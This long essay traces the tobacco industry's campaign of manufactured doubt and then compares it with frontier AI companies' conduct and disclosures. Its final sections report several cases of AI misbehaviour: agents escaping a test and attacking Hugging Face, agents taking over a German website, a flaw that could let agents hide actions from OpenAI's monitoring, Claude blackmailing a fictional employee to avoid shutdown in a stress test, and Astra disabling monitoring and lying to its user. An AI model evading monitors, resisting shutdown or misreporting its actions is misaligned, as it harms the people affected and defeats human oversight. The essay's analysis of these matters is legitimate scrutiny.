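In December 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in 44% of the mice whose backs they painted with it. The press covered the story widely. On 14 December the heads of every major American cigarette company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*.

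The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described this agreement in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009). The agreement would have removed a commercial reason to develop a safer cigarette, since the maker could not have advertised the difference. It did not last long, because the companies were soon competing to sell filtered cigarettes.

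According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's founder, John Hill, persuaded the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said they considered people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". To do this, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

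By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's 2010 brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research in February 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

Even so, a company could truthfully say in 1954, as the Frank Statement did, that experts disagreed. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later ruled against the industry, accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, as the headings of her opinion show (Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). The statement's claim that the companies believed their products harmless was much harder to defend.

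### How manufactured doubt works

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled. The tobacco companies only needed smokers, journalists and legislators to think that the safety of cigarettes was still an open question, and they maintained that impression for more than 40 years.

Through the council, the companies gave universities more than $200 million for research that was real but mostly irrelevant to whether cigarettes cause cancer. Much of it was good work on how cancer begins in cells. Every grant let the companies say that scientists were still investigating. Yet when Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grant holders in 1989, a large majority said that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases.

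Company lawyers chose other projects for their likely results and directed them through special accounts. The companies then cited the scientists on these projects as independent without mentioning who had paid them.

The companies also kept asking for more proof. Nobody could meet a demand for experimental proof in humans, because no ethical scientist could order some people to smoke for 30 years and forbid others to start. Statistical evidence always leaves room for another explanation. Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician and paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer.

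Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene causes the extra cancers. A share *a* of smokers and a smaller share *b* of non-smokers carry the gene, which adds *x* times the normal risk. The risk to smokers, divided by the risk to non-smokers, is then

(1 + ax) / (1 + bx)

This is less than a/b, however dangerous the gene is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, more than 108% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. Nobody had found a gene that came close to meeting this condition.

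An honest sceptic could have raised Fisher's objection in 1957. After 1959, a sceptic needed to say what gene could be so much more common in smokers than in non-smokers, or what other evidence would settle the matter. The companies did neither and continued to call for more research.

News reports that quoted one scientist from each side made the disagreement look more even than it was. Hill & Knowlton also published a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", a headline quoted in the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo. The item may well have been true, but it was irrelevant because nobody claimed that smoking caused every case of lung cancer.

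The best-known description of the method comes from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* attributes the proposal, as an educated guess, to a marketing supervisor. The company developed advertisements for its Kool cigarettes that included text about smoking and disease, and tested them on focus groups.

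A marketing proposal is weak evidence of what the heads of the industry intended. A memo of 1 May 1972 is better evidence, because Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity group, wrote it to the institute's president. In a passage that SourceWatch quotes, he described a "holding strategy" of nearly 20 years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

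Several people inside the companies had long since made up their minds about smoking. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* adds that he admitted cigarettes cause lung cancer, which slightly overstates the passage. Yeaman was predicting what a government committee would conclude, though he also wrote that the odds were greatly against proving that smoke played no part in the disease.

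### A mild warning that protected the companies

Yeaman expected the committee's report to bring demands for warnings, limits on advertising and higher taxes. He suggested that the industry put a mild warning on its packs first. Companies had usually won lawsuits by arguing that smokers knew the risk and accepted it, and a printed warning would make that argument nearly unbeatable.

The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 drew on more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In April the tobacco companies adopted a voluntary advertising code. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21 or use athletes to endorse cigarettes, and gave an administrator the power to fine them up to $100,000. The code did not require them to tell anyone that smoking was dangerous.

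The Federal Trade Commission wanted more. In June it issued a rule that would have made companies state, on packs and in every advertisement, that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress overrode the rule in 1965 with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act:

| | Commission's rule, 1964 | Act of Congress, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Dangerous, and may cause death from cancer | "May be hazardous to your health" |
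| Warning on packs | Required | Required |
| Warning in advertisements | Required | Not required, and regulators could not require one until July 1969 |
| Stronger warnings on packs from states | Not addressed | Prohibited |

The Act passed the Senate by 72 votes to 5. Some senators who wanted to protect the public voted for it because any warning was better than none, and legislators from tobacco-growing states had farmers to protect. But the Act closely matched what Yeaman had wanted. Congress widened the preemption in 1969, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 version barred some lawsuits over inadequate warnings, though not lawsuits for fraud.

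The companies accepted another restriction in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to broadcast warnings against smoking, and consumption had fallen. Congress banned broadcast advertising from January 1971. Most of the warnings then disappeared, and consumption per adult rose again for a few years.

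British companies relied more on voluntary agreements. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company showed that the industry knew these agreements did not work but promoted them to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. After one agreement to limit children's exposure to cigarette marketing, researchers found that children were still widely exposed.

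### State laws against city rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, growing evidence that smoke harms non-smokers led many cities to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level, where health campaigners knew the councillors. So its first priority was to move the decision to Congress or, failing that, to the state legislatures.

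Many states passed the laws the tobacco industry wanted. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* reports that 33 of the 50 states barred local governments at some point between 1999 and 2021 from making their own rules on smoke-free air, sales to young people or tobacco licences. Eighteen of them preempted local smoke-free rules for indoor workplaces, and 11 of those did so for the whole period. Illinois, New Jersey and several others ended workplace preemption in the 2000s.

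The effect of preemption on the number of local rules is hard to demonstrate. In 2001, states with preemption averaged 34.8 local smoking ordinances, compared with 80.8 in other states, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health*. The difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much from state to state. California and Massachusetts together had 1,177 ordinances, and without them the average for states without preemption falls to about 48. Some states with preemption also left older ordinances in place.

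Voters could defeat preemption when they understood it. In 1994, Philip Morris led a campaign for a California ballot measure that was presented as a statewide smoking restriction. It would have replaced stronger local rules with a weaker statewide standard, and about 71% of voters rejected it.

The industry also slowed federal action on secondhand smoke. In a strategy it called "sand in the gears", Philip Morris used political and procedural objections to obstruct the Environmental Protection Agency. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that this delayed the agency's risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. This is one of the few cases where anyone has measured how long the industry's tactics delayed a particular decision.

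### What ended the delay

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since 1954 with almost no success. The US health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* explains that the companies deliberately made each case so expensive that few people could afford to bring one. Litigation did not seriously affect the industry until the 1990s.

In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents from someone calling himself "Mr. Butts". Merrell Williams, who had worked for one of the company's law firms, had copied them. *JAMA* published a series of papers on the documents, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Another, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how lawyers helped choose the research the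 industry funded.

Also in May 1994, Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health insurance, and other states followed. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not work well against a state seeking to recover its own costs. Liggett, the smallest of the main companies, broke with the others, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and cooperated with the states.

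In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the states agreed on a settlement that needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out would have given the Food and Drug Administration broad powers over tobacco. It would also have fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if smoking among young people did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. The companies turned against the bill and spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking it. The bill failed in the Senate in June 1998.

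The companies reached a narrower agreement with 46 states that November. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years, limit their marketing, publish millions of internal documents, and close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. The agreement contained no targets for youth smoking and gave the Food and Drug Administration no new powers. The largest companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the cost. The higher prices led some of them to quit.

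The federal government sued separately under a law written for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had committed fraud. They had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people, and had suppressed research. They had also misled people about "light" cigarettes, which roughly 80% of American smokers then used, according to an anti-tobacco campaigner quoted by CNNMoney (2006). Smokers of these brands puffed harder or more often to get their usual dose of nicotine, and so took in more tar.

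Kessler found, however, that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept less dangerous cigarettes off the market. During the trial, an appeals court had ruled that the government could not make the companies give up their past profits. Kessler ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the advertisements for more than a decade, until 2017 and 2018, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts.

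Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the law. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. Protecting that lead may well have been part of Philip Morris's motive, but the law still gave the public a regulator, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

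### How much the campaign explains

Smoking declined slowly in the United States:

| Year | Event | American adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Frank Statement | About 45% |
| 1965 | Labelling Act | 42% |
| 1998 | Settlement with the states | 24% |
| 2006 | Kessler's ruling | 21% |
| 2023 | | About 11% |

In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking and second-hand smoke had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Tobacco still kills over 8 million people a year worldwide (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023, *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*).

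Historians disagree about how many of these deaths to blame on the companies' campaign. Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the industry undercut public health efforts and regulation by creating a scientific controversy. Robert Proctor of Stanford takes a similar view, and both have testified against the companies. Historians who testified for the companies have argued that Americans knew the danger all along. Proctor summarises this defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

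Polls found that by mid-1954 about 90% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about 40% believed it. Tobacco companies were paying to keep people who had heard the warning from believing it. A Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

But many people resisted the evidence without help from the industry. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* (2005) recounts that Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of doctors and scientists to accept his conclusions. Most of them had grown up among smokers, and many smoked themselves. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, also blames universities, foundations and health organisations for preferring endless research to action, although it traces that habit to the industry's research committee.

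Governments needed the money that tobacco brought in. Tobacco duty supplied about a seventh of the British government's revenue in the early 1950s. In France and Japan the state made and sold cigarettes, and neither country acted quickly. The governments' own commercial interest as sellers, rather than private lobbying, can explain those delays. In West Germany, government and industry interests worked together. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how tobacco firms lobbied the new government after the war and made their industry an important part of its trade policy, despite lingering worries about health.

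Addiction would have kept many people smoking even if the companies had told the truth in 1954. In 2022, when almost nobody disputed the danger, about two thirds of American smokers wanted to stop and just over half tried, but fewer than one in ten succeeded. The companies were partly responsible for this addiction, however, because they adjusted nicotine levels to sustain it and denied that it existed.

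Between 1951 and 1971, cigarette consumption fell by more than half among male British doctors but hardly changed among British men in general. Doctors were as exposed to addiction and custom as other men, but they could judge the research for themselves. They also saw lung cancer patients at work and differed from other men in many other ways. Even so, the gap suggests that many more people would have stopped smoking if they had found the evidence as convincing as doctors did.

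The campaign probably did more to hold back laws and lawsuits than to keep people smoking, and its effect was greatest after 1964, when honest scientific disagreement had largely ended. Proctor estimates that one person dies for roughly every million cigarettes smoked, and Americans smoked about 500 billion a year in the 1960s. Even if the campaign accounted for only a tenth of that consumption over ten years, it would have caused about 500,000 deaths.

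## How far AI resembles lead, tobacco and asbestos

Critics often accuse technology companies of copying the tobacco industry. Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) uses his remark to argue that social media and AI companies fight regulation as cigarette makers did. But Kendall was talking about making Facebook addictive, not about fighting regulation. The main attempt to supply better evidence is a study of news reports.

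### What 100 news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies influence or escape regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

Of the 100 articles, 25 were a random sample from a set that experts had collected on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers independently labelled every article. They chose the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They settled the final labels by discussion, so the counts depend heavily on judgement.

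The most common patterns were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14%. The arguments that most often accompanied these patterns were that regulation stifles innovation (16%), is red tape (15%), and harms the national interest.

The two sets of articles gave very different results:

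| Pattern or argument | 25 articles from the experts' set | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Regulation is red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Regulation harms competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Thousands of people lobby on AI in Washington alone, but Reuters seldom reports routine lobbying, whereas the experts were looking for it. The study's results therefore depend on what journalists wrote about and which stories the researchers picked. This selection may also explain why law-breaking features so heavily, because the researchers kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained a word such as "antitrust" or "rule", or the name of a large company. The laws in question mostly concerned competition, privacy, copyright and labour, and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

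Birhane and colleagues also built their list partly from earlier studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and they did not test it on an industry whose product turned out to be safe. They were therefore likely to find a resemblance. They acknowledge that the study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. The study is most useful as a list of things to look for.

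Makers of harmless products also lobby, complain about red tape and prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of industries with a dangerous product and 80% of those with a safe one resist regulation. Seeing an industry resist then multiplies the odds that its product is dangerous by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If 50% of the dangerous industries and 5% of the safe ones suppress unfavourable research, seeing suppression multiplies the odds by ten. Proof that AI companies had suppressed such research would therefore support the comparison with lead, tobacco and asbestos much better than a longer list of lobbying tactics.

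### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature | Lead, asbestos and tobacco | Frontier AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Doctors counted the sick and the dead, often decades late | AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but catastrophe is still a forecast |
| Evidence | Industry controlled most research on lead and some on asbestos, but not the main studies of smoking | Outsiders can test released models, but need permission to study unreleased ones |
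| Public statements | Companies denied the danger or played it down | Several company leaders announce it |
| Disagreement between companies | Rare | Frequent and public |
| Substitutes | Existed for many uses of lead and asbestos, and nobody needed cigarettes | Existing models can do much of the same work |
| Foreign rival | A minor argument | A central argument |
| Liability | Reached the companies after decades | Could cover ordinary accidents, but not a catastrophe |
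| Time before harm is irreversible | Decades for a population, though many victims never recovered | Possibly a few years |

Nobody can study a sample of AI catastrophes in the way that Edward Merewether examined 363 asbestos workers, or Doll and Hill interviewed 709 patients with lung cancer. The attack on Hugging Face proved that AI agents can escape from a test and do damage, but nobody can work out from it how likely they are to do something vastly worse. A person who doubts that risk today is more like an honest sceptic at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol than a tobacco executive in 1965. It is unfair to accuse them of manufacturing doubt, because the evidence is not settled.

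The comparison with 1925 is still not reassuring, because the Kehoe rule would be far more dangerous for a product whose first conclusive proof of harm might be the catastrophe itself.

Lead, asbestos and tobacco are also a biased sample, because people remember them as cases in which the warnings were right. Some alarms about technology have been wrong or premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

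In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were clear cases of governments regulating a risk that turned out not to justify it. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Many of the other risks were real or still debated by scientists. This suggests that needless regulation is rarer than critics think. But the cases mostly concerned chemicals, food and disease, so they offer little evidence about how often people are wrong when they forecast what a new kind of machine will do.

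#### Who holds the evidence

Jones and Sunderland argue that technology companies have an advantage cigarette makers lacked, because they control the data that researchers need to study their products. The argument mainly concerns social media, but it also applies to frontier AI. Outsiders can test a released AI model, just as they could buy cigarettes and test the smoke. But the dangers that worry researchers most may first appear during training or when a company uses a new model internally, and outsiders can study those only with the company's permission.

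This most closely resembles the history of lead, where the industry paid for nearly all the research. But AI companies have let outsiders see more than Ethyl did. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had tested each other's released models that summer and published the results. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

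But a company can end such an arrangement or keep it short. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let evaluators work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

#### Rivals at home and abroad

AI companies have never been united in the way cigarette companies were for the four decades before Liggett broke with the others. In August 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) described an industry split between an "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp". This split gives the public some protection, since each company has a reason to expose the others' mistakes, but it does less to expose practices that all of them share, such as keeping the design of their models secret.

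The argument about China has no close parallel in the older cases. Makers of leaded petrol and asbestos appealed to national industry and the needs of war, but an American town that stopped using lead paint did not become more exposed to lead from China. By contrast, a slowdown in the United States alone would not protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese model. Amodei called this "the toughest dilemma" in an interview reported by CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also objected that a complete ban would mean giving up medical cures.

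Slowing AI development would disrupt users less than a ban would. Refiners needed something else to stop engine knock when they removed lead, but a bank or a hospital could keep using this year's AI model while developers tested the next one. There is no substitute for the future benefits a stronger model might bring, such as a new cancer treatment. But those benefits are forecasts, as the dangers are, and companies that ask for proof of the dangers should accept the same standard of proof for the benefits.

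#### Lawsuits and time

Lawsuits forced the older companies to pay compensation and made the asbestos letters and millions of tobacco documents public. An AI developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, but lawsuits over smaller accidents could still reveal internal documents before anything worse happened. For catastrophic risk, that disclosure may be more valuable than the compensation.

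If the forecasts for AI are right, delay matters more than it did for lead or tobacco. Even after half a century of leaded petrol, the lead in American children's blood fell quickly once drivers burned less of it. Philip Morris delayed a federal report on second-hand smoke by two and a half years, and regulators could still act afterwards. Paul Christiano's 15% estimate for a catastrophic loss of control covers only three years, and Amodei hoped a slowdown would give safety research an extra year or two. On these estimates, a delay that would have been minor in the history of tobacco could use up most of the time available. If the estimates are badly wrong, an unnecessary slowdown would still hurt people, including patients who died waiting for a treatment, but governments could end it.

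### Whether a public warning is the opposite of concealment

Cigarette makers told smokers in 1954 that their products were not injurious, whereas the heads of three AI companies told the public in 2023 that AI might cause extinction. In September 2026, Amodei told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) notes that he exempted Anthropic from the charge, and that no other head of a frontier developer had used the word "lied" about the industry before. An accusation against competitors is weak evidence when the accuser's own company benefits from it. Still, it is hard to imagine the head of a cigarette company saying this in the 1950s.

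Hiding a danger delays action by keeping people ignorant. An honest warning removes that obstacle but leaves the others in place. A company can warn openly of a danger and still resist rules. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, yet OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, perhaps because it sincerely believed the bill was the wrong remedy.

A warning also helps people less when they cannot act on it alone. Many British doctors quit smoking after reading the research. Someone who believes Amodei's warnings about AI can cancel a Claude subscription but will still face the same risk of catastrophe. Only governments and developers can do much to reduce that risk, so the public gains little from a warning unless one of them acts.

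Some warnings protect the company that issues them, as the mild label on cigarette packs protected tobacco companies in court. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus could similarly help the company defend itself against shareholders who sue after an accident.

Critics accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He replied that people could already verify some of his claims, while others depended on the future (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, November 2025).

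Specific results that outsiders can check are better evidence of openness than general warnings. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional employee in a stress test after learning that he planned to shut it down. Tobacco companies did not volunteer such findings about their own cigarettes. The disclosure was less damaging to Anthropic than it looks, because the company also said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies had done the same, and that it had since corrected Claude's behaviour. But it still gave critics something specific to investigate.

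### What AI's equivalent of the asbestos letters would be

The asbestos letters were damning because they recorded executives agreeing to keep a known danger quiet. The equivalent for AI would be a record that a company had learned something specific about the danger of its own models and hidden it from people who needed to know, to protect its business. Examples would include an email telling staff to cut a bad result from a published safety report, or an order not to run a test because the result might be embarrassing.

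Large technology companies have been accused of suppressing or altering research on subjects other than catastrophic risk. Jones and Sunderland cite a 2021 Reuters report that Google's internal reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid portraying its technology negatively. In 2025 several whistleblowers said that Meta's managers and lawyers had shut down research pointing to harm to children. No comparable document about catastrophic risk appears to have become public. That is only mildly reassuring, because the asbestos letters stayed in company files for about 40 years.

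AI companies do withhold a good deal of information, and some of it is hard to judge:

| Information | What the public received | Possible reason besides profit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' review of OpenAI's monitoring system, July and August 2026 | A broad summary | Details could help attackers evade the monitoring |
| METR's review of private data at Anthropic | No published findings | Other developers could use the data to advance faster |
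| The architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models | Nothing, and its evaluators do not receive it either | Thieves and rivals could copy the design |
| The takeover of a German website by OpenAI's agents | Nothing for weeks | Time to investigate |

The delay over the German website comes closest to ordinary concealment, since people elsewhere could have used the warning to protect their own systems. The monitoring review is a less clear case. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed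 the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Security was a good reason to keep the details private, but not to stop the evaluators from disclosing that OpenAI had removed something.

Architecture is the hardest case because a company can have an ordinary commercial reason to hide what a safety researcher needs to see. The design of an AI model is a valuable trade secret, and it can also determine whether people can follow the model's reasoning. By contrast, when asbestos companies removed the mouse tumour findings from the Saranac report, they hid nothing that a competitor could have used to make a better product.

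In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on somewhat better terms, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions. Unlike the Saranac Laboratory, Apollo is protected from removal requests made just because a finding is unfavourable, and it may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

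Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get the same access as an employee, but their access is still much narrower. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR will study a single large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce cannot publish its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The arrangement therefore depends on employees feeling free to talk, but OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

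### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak, and around the start of October it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

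Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all pushed for more caution. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that all developers agree to avoid designs that prevent people from reading a model's reasoning.

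Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators suspected the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later in simultaneous meetings.

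OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain what the breach was. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

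The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

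Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what Wang did wrong.

Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that he later said part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people.

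The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. Any company might dismiss employees who leaked its most valuable designs, and employment law or privacy may limit what OpenAI can reveal. But OpenAI has not shown that any of the three leaked anything, and its record also makes outsiders suspicious. In 2024 it reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and a third, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his shares to remain free to criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* described both cases at the time. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the new dismissals believed the researchers, but accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons it could not share.

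If OpenAI's account is right, it acted to protect trade secrets; if the researchers' account is right, it punished them for seeking scrutiny that might have exposed those secrets. Either way, the commercial value of the model's design limited what safety staff could discuss with outsiders.

Whatever the motive, the dismissals can also discourage other employees from speaking up. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was happening. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

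OpenAI has continued to publish some unfavourable findings. It later disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. A company trying to hide every sign of danger would not have released this. The researchers also published their letter about a week after losing their jobs, whereas the asbestos companies kept the Saranac cancer findings out of print for years.
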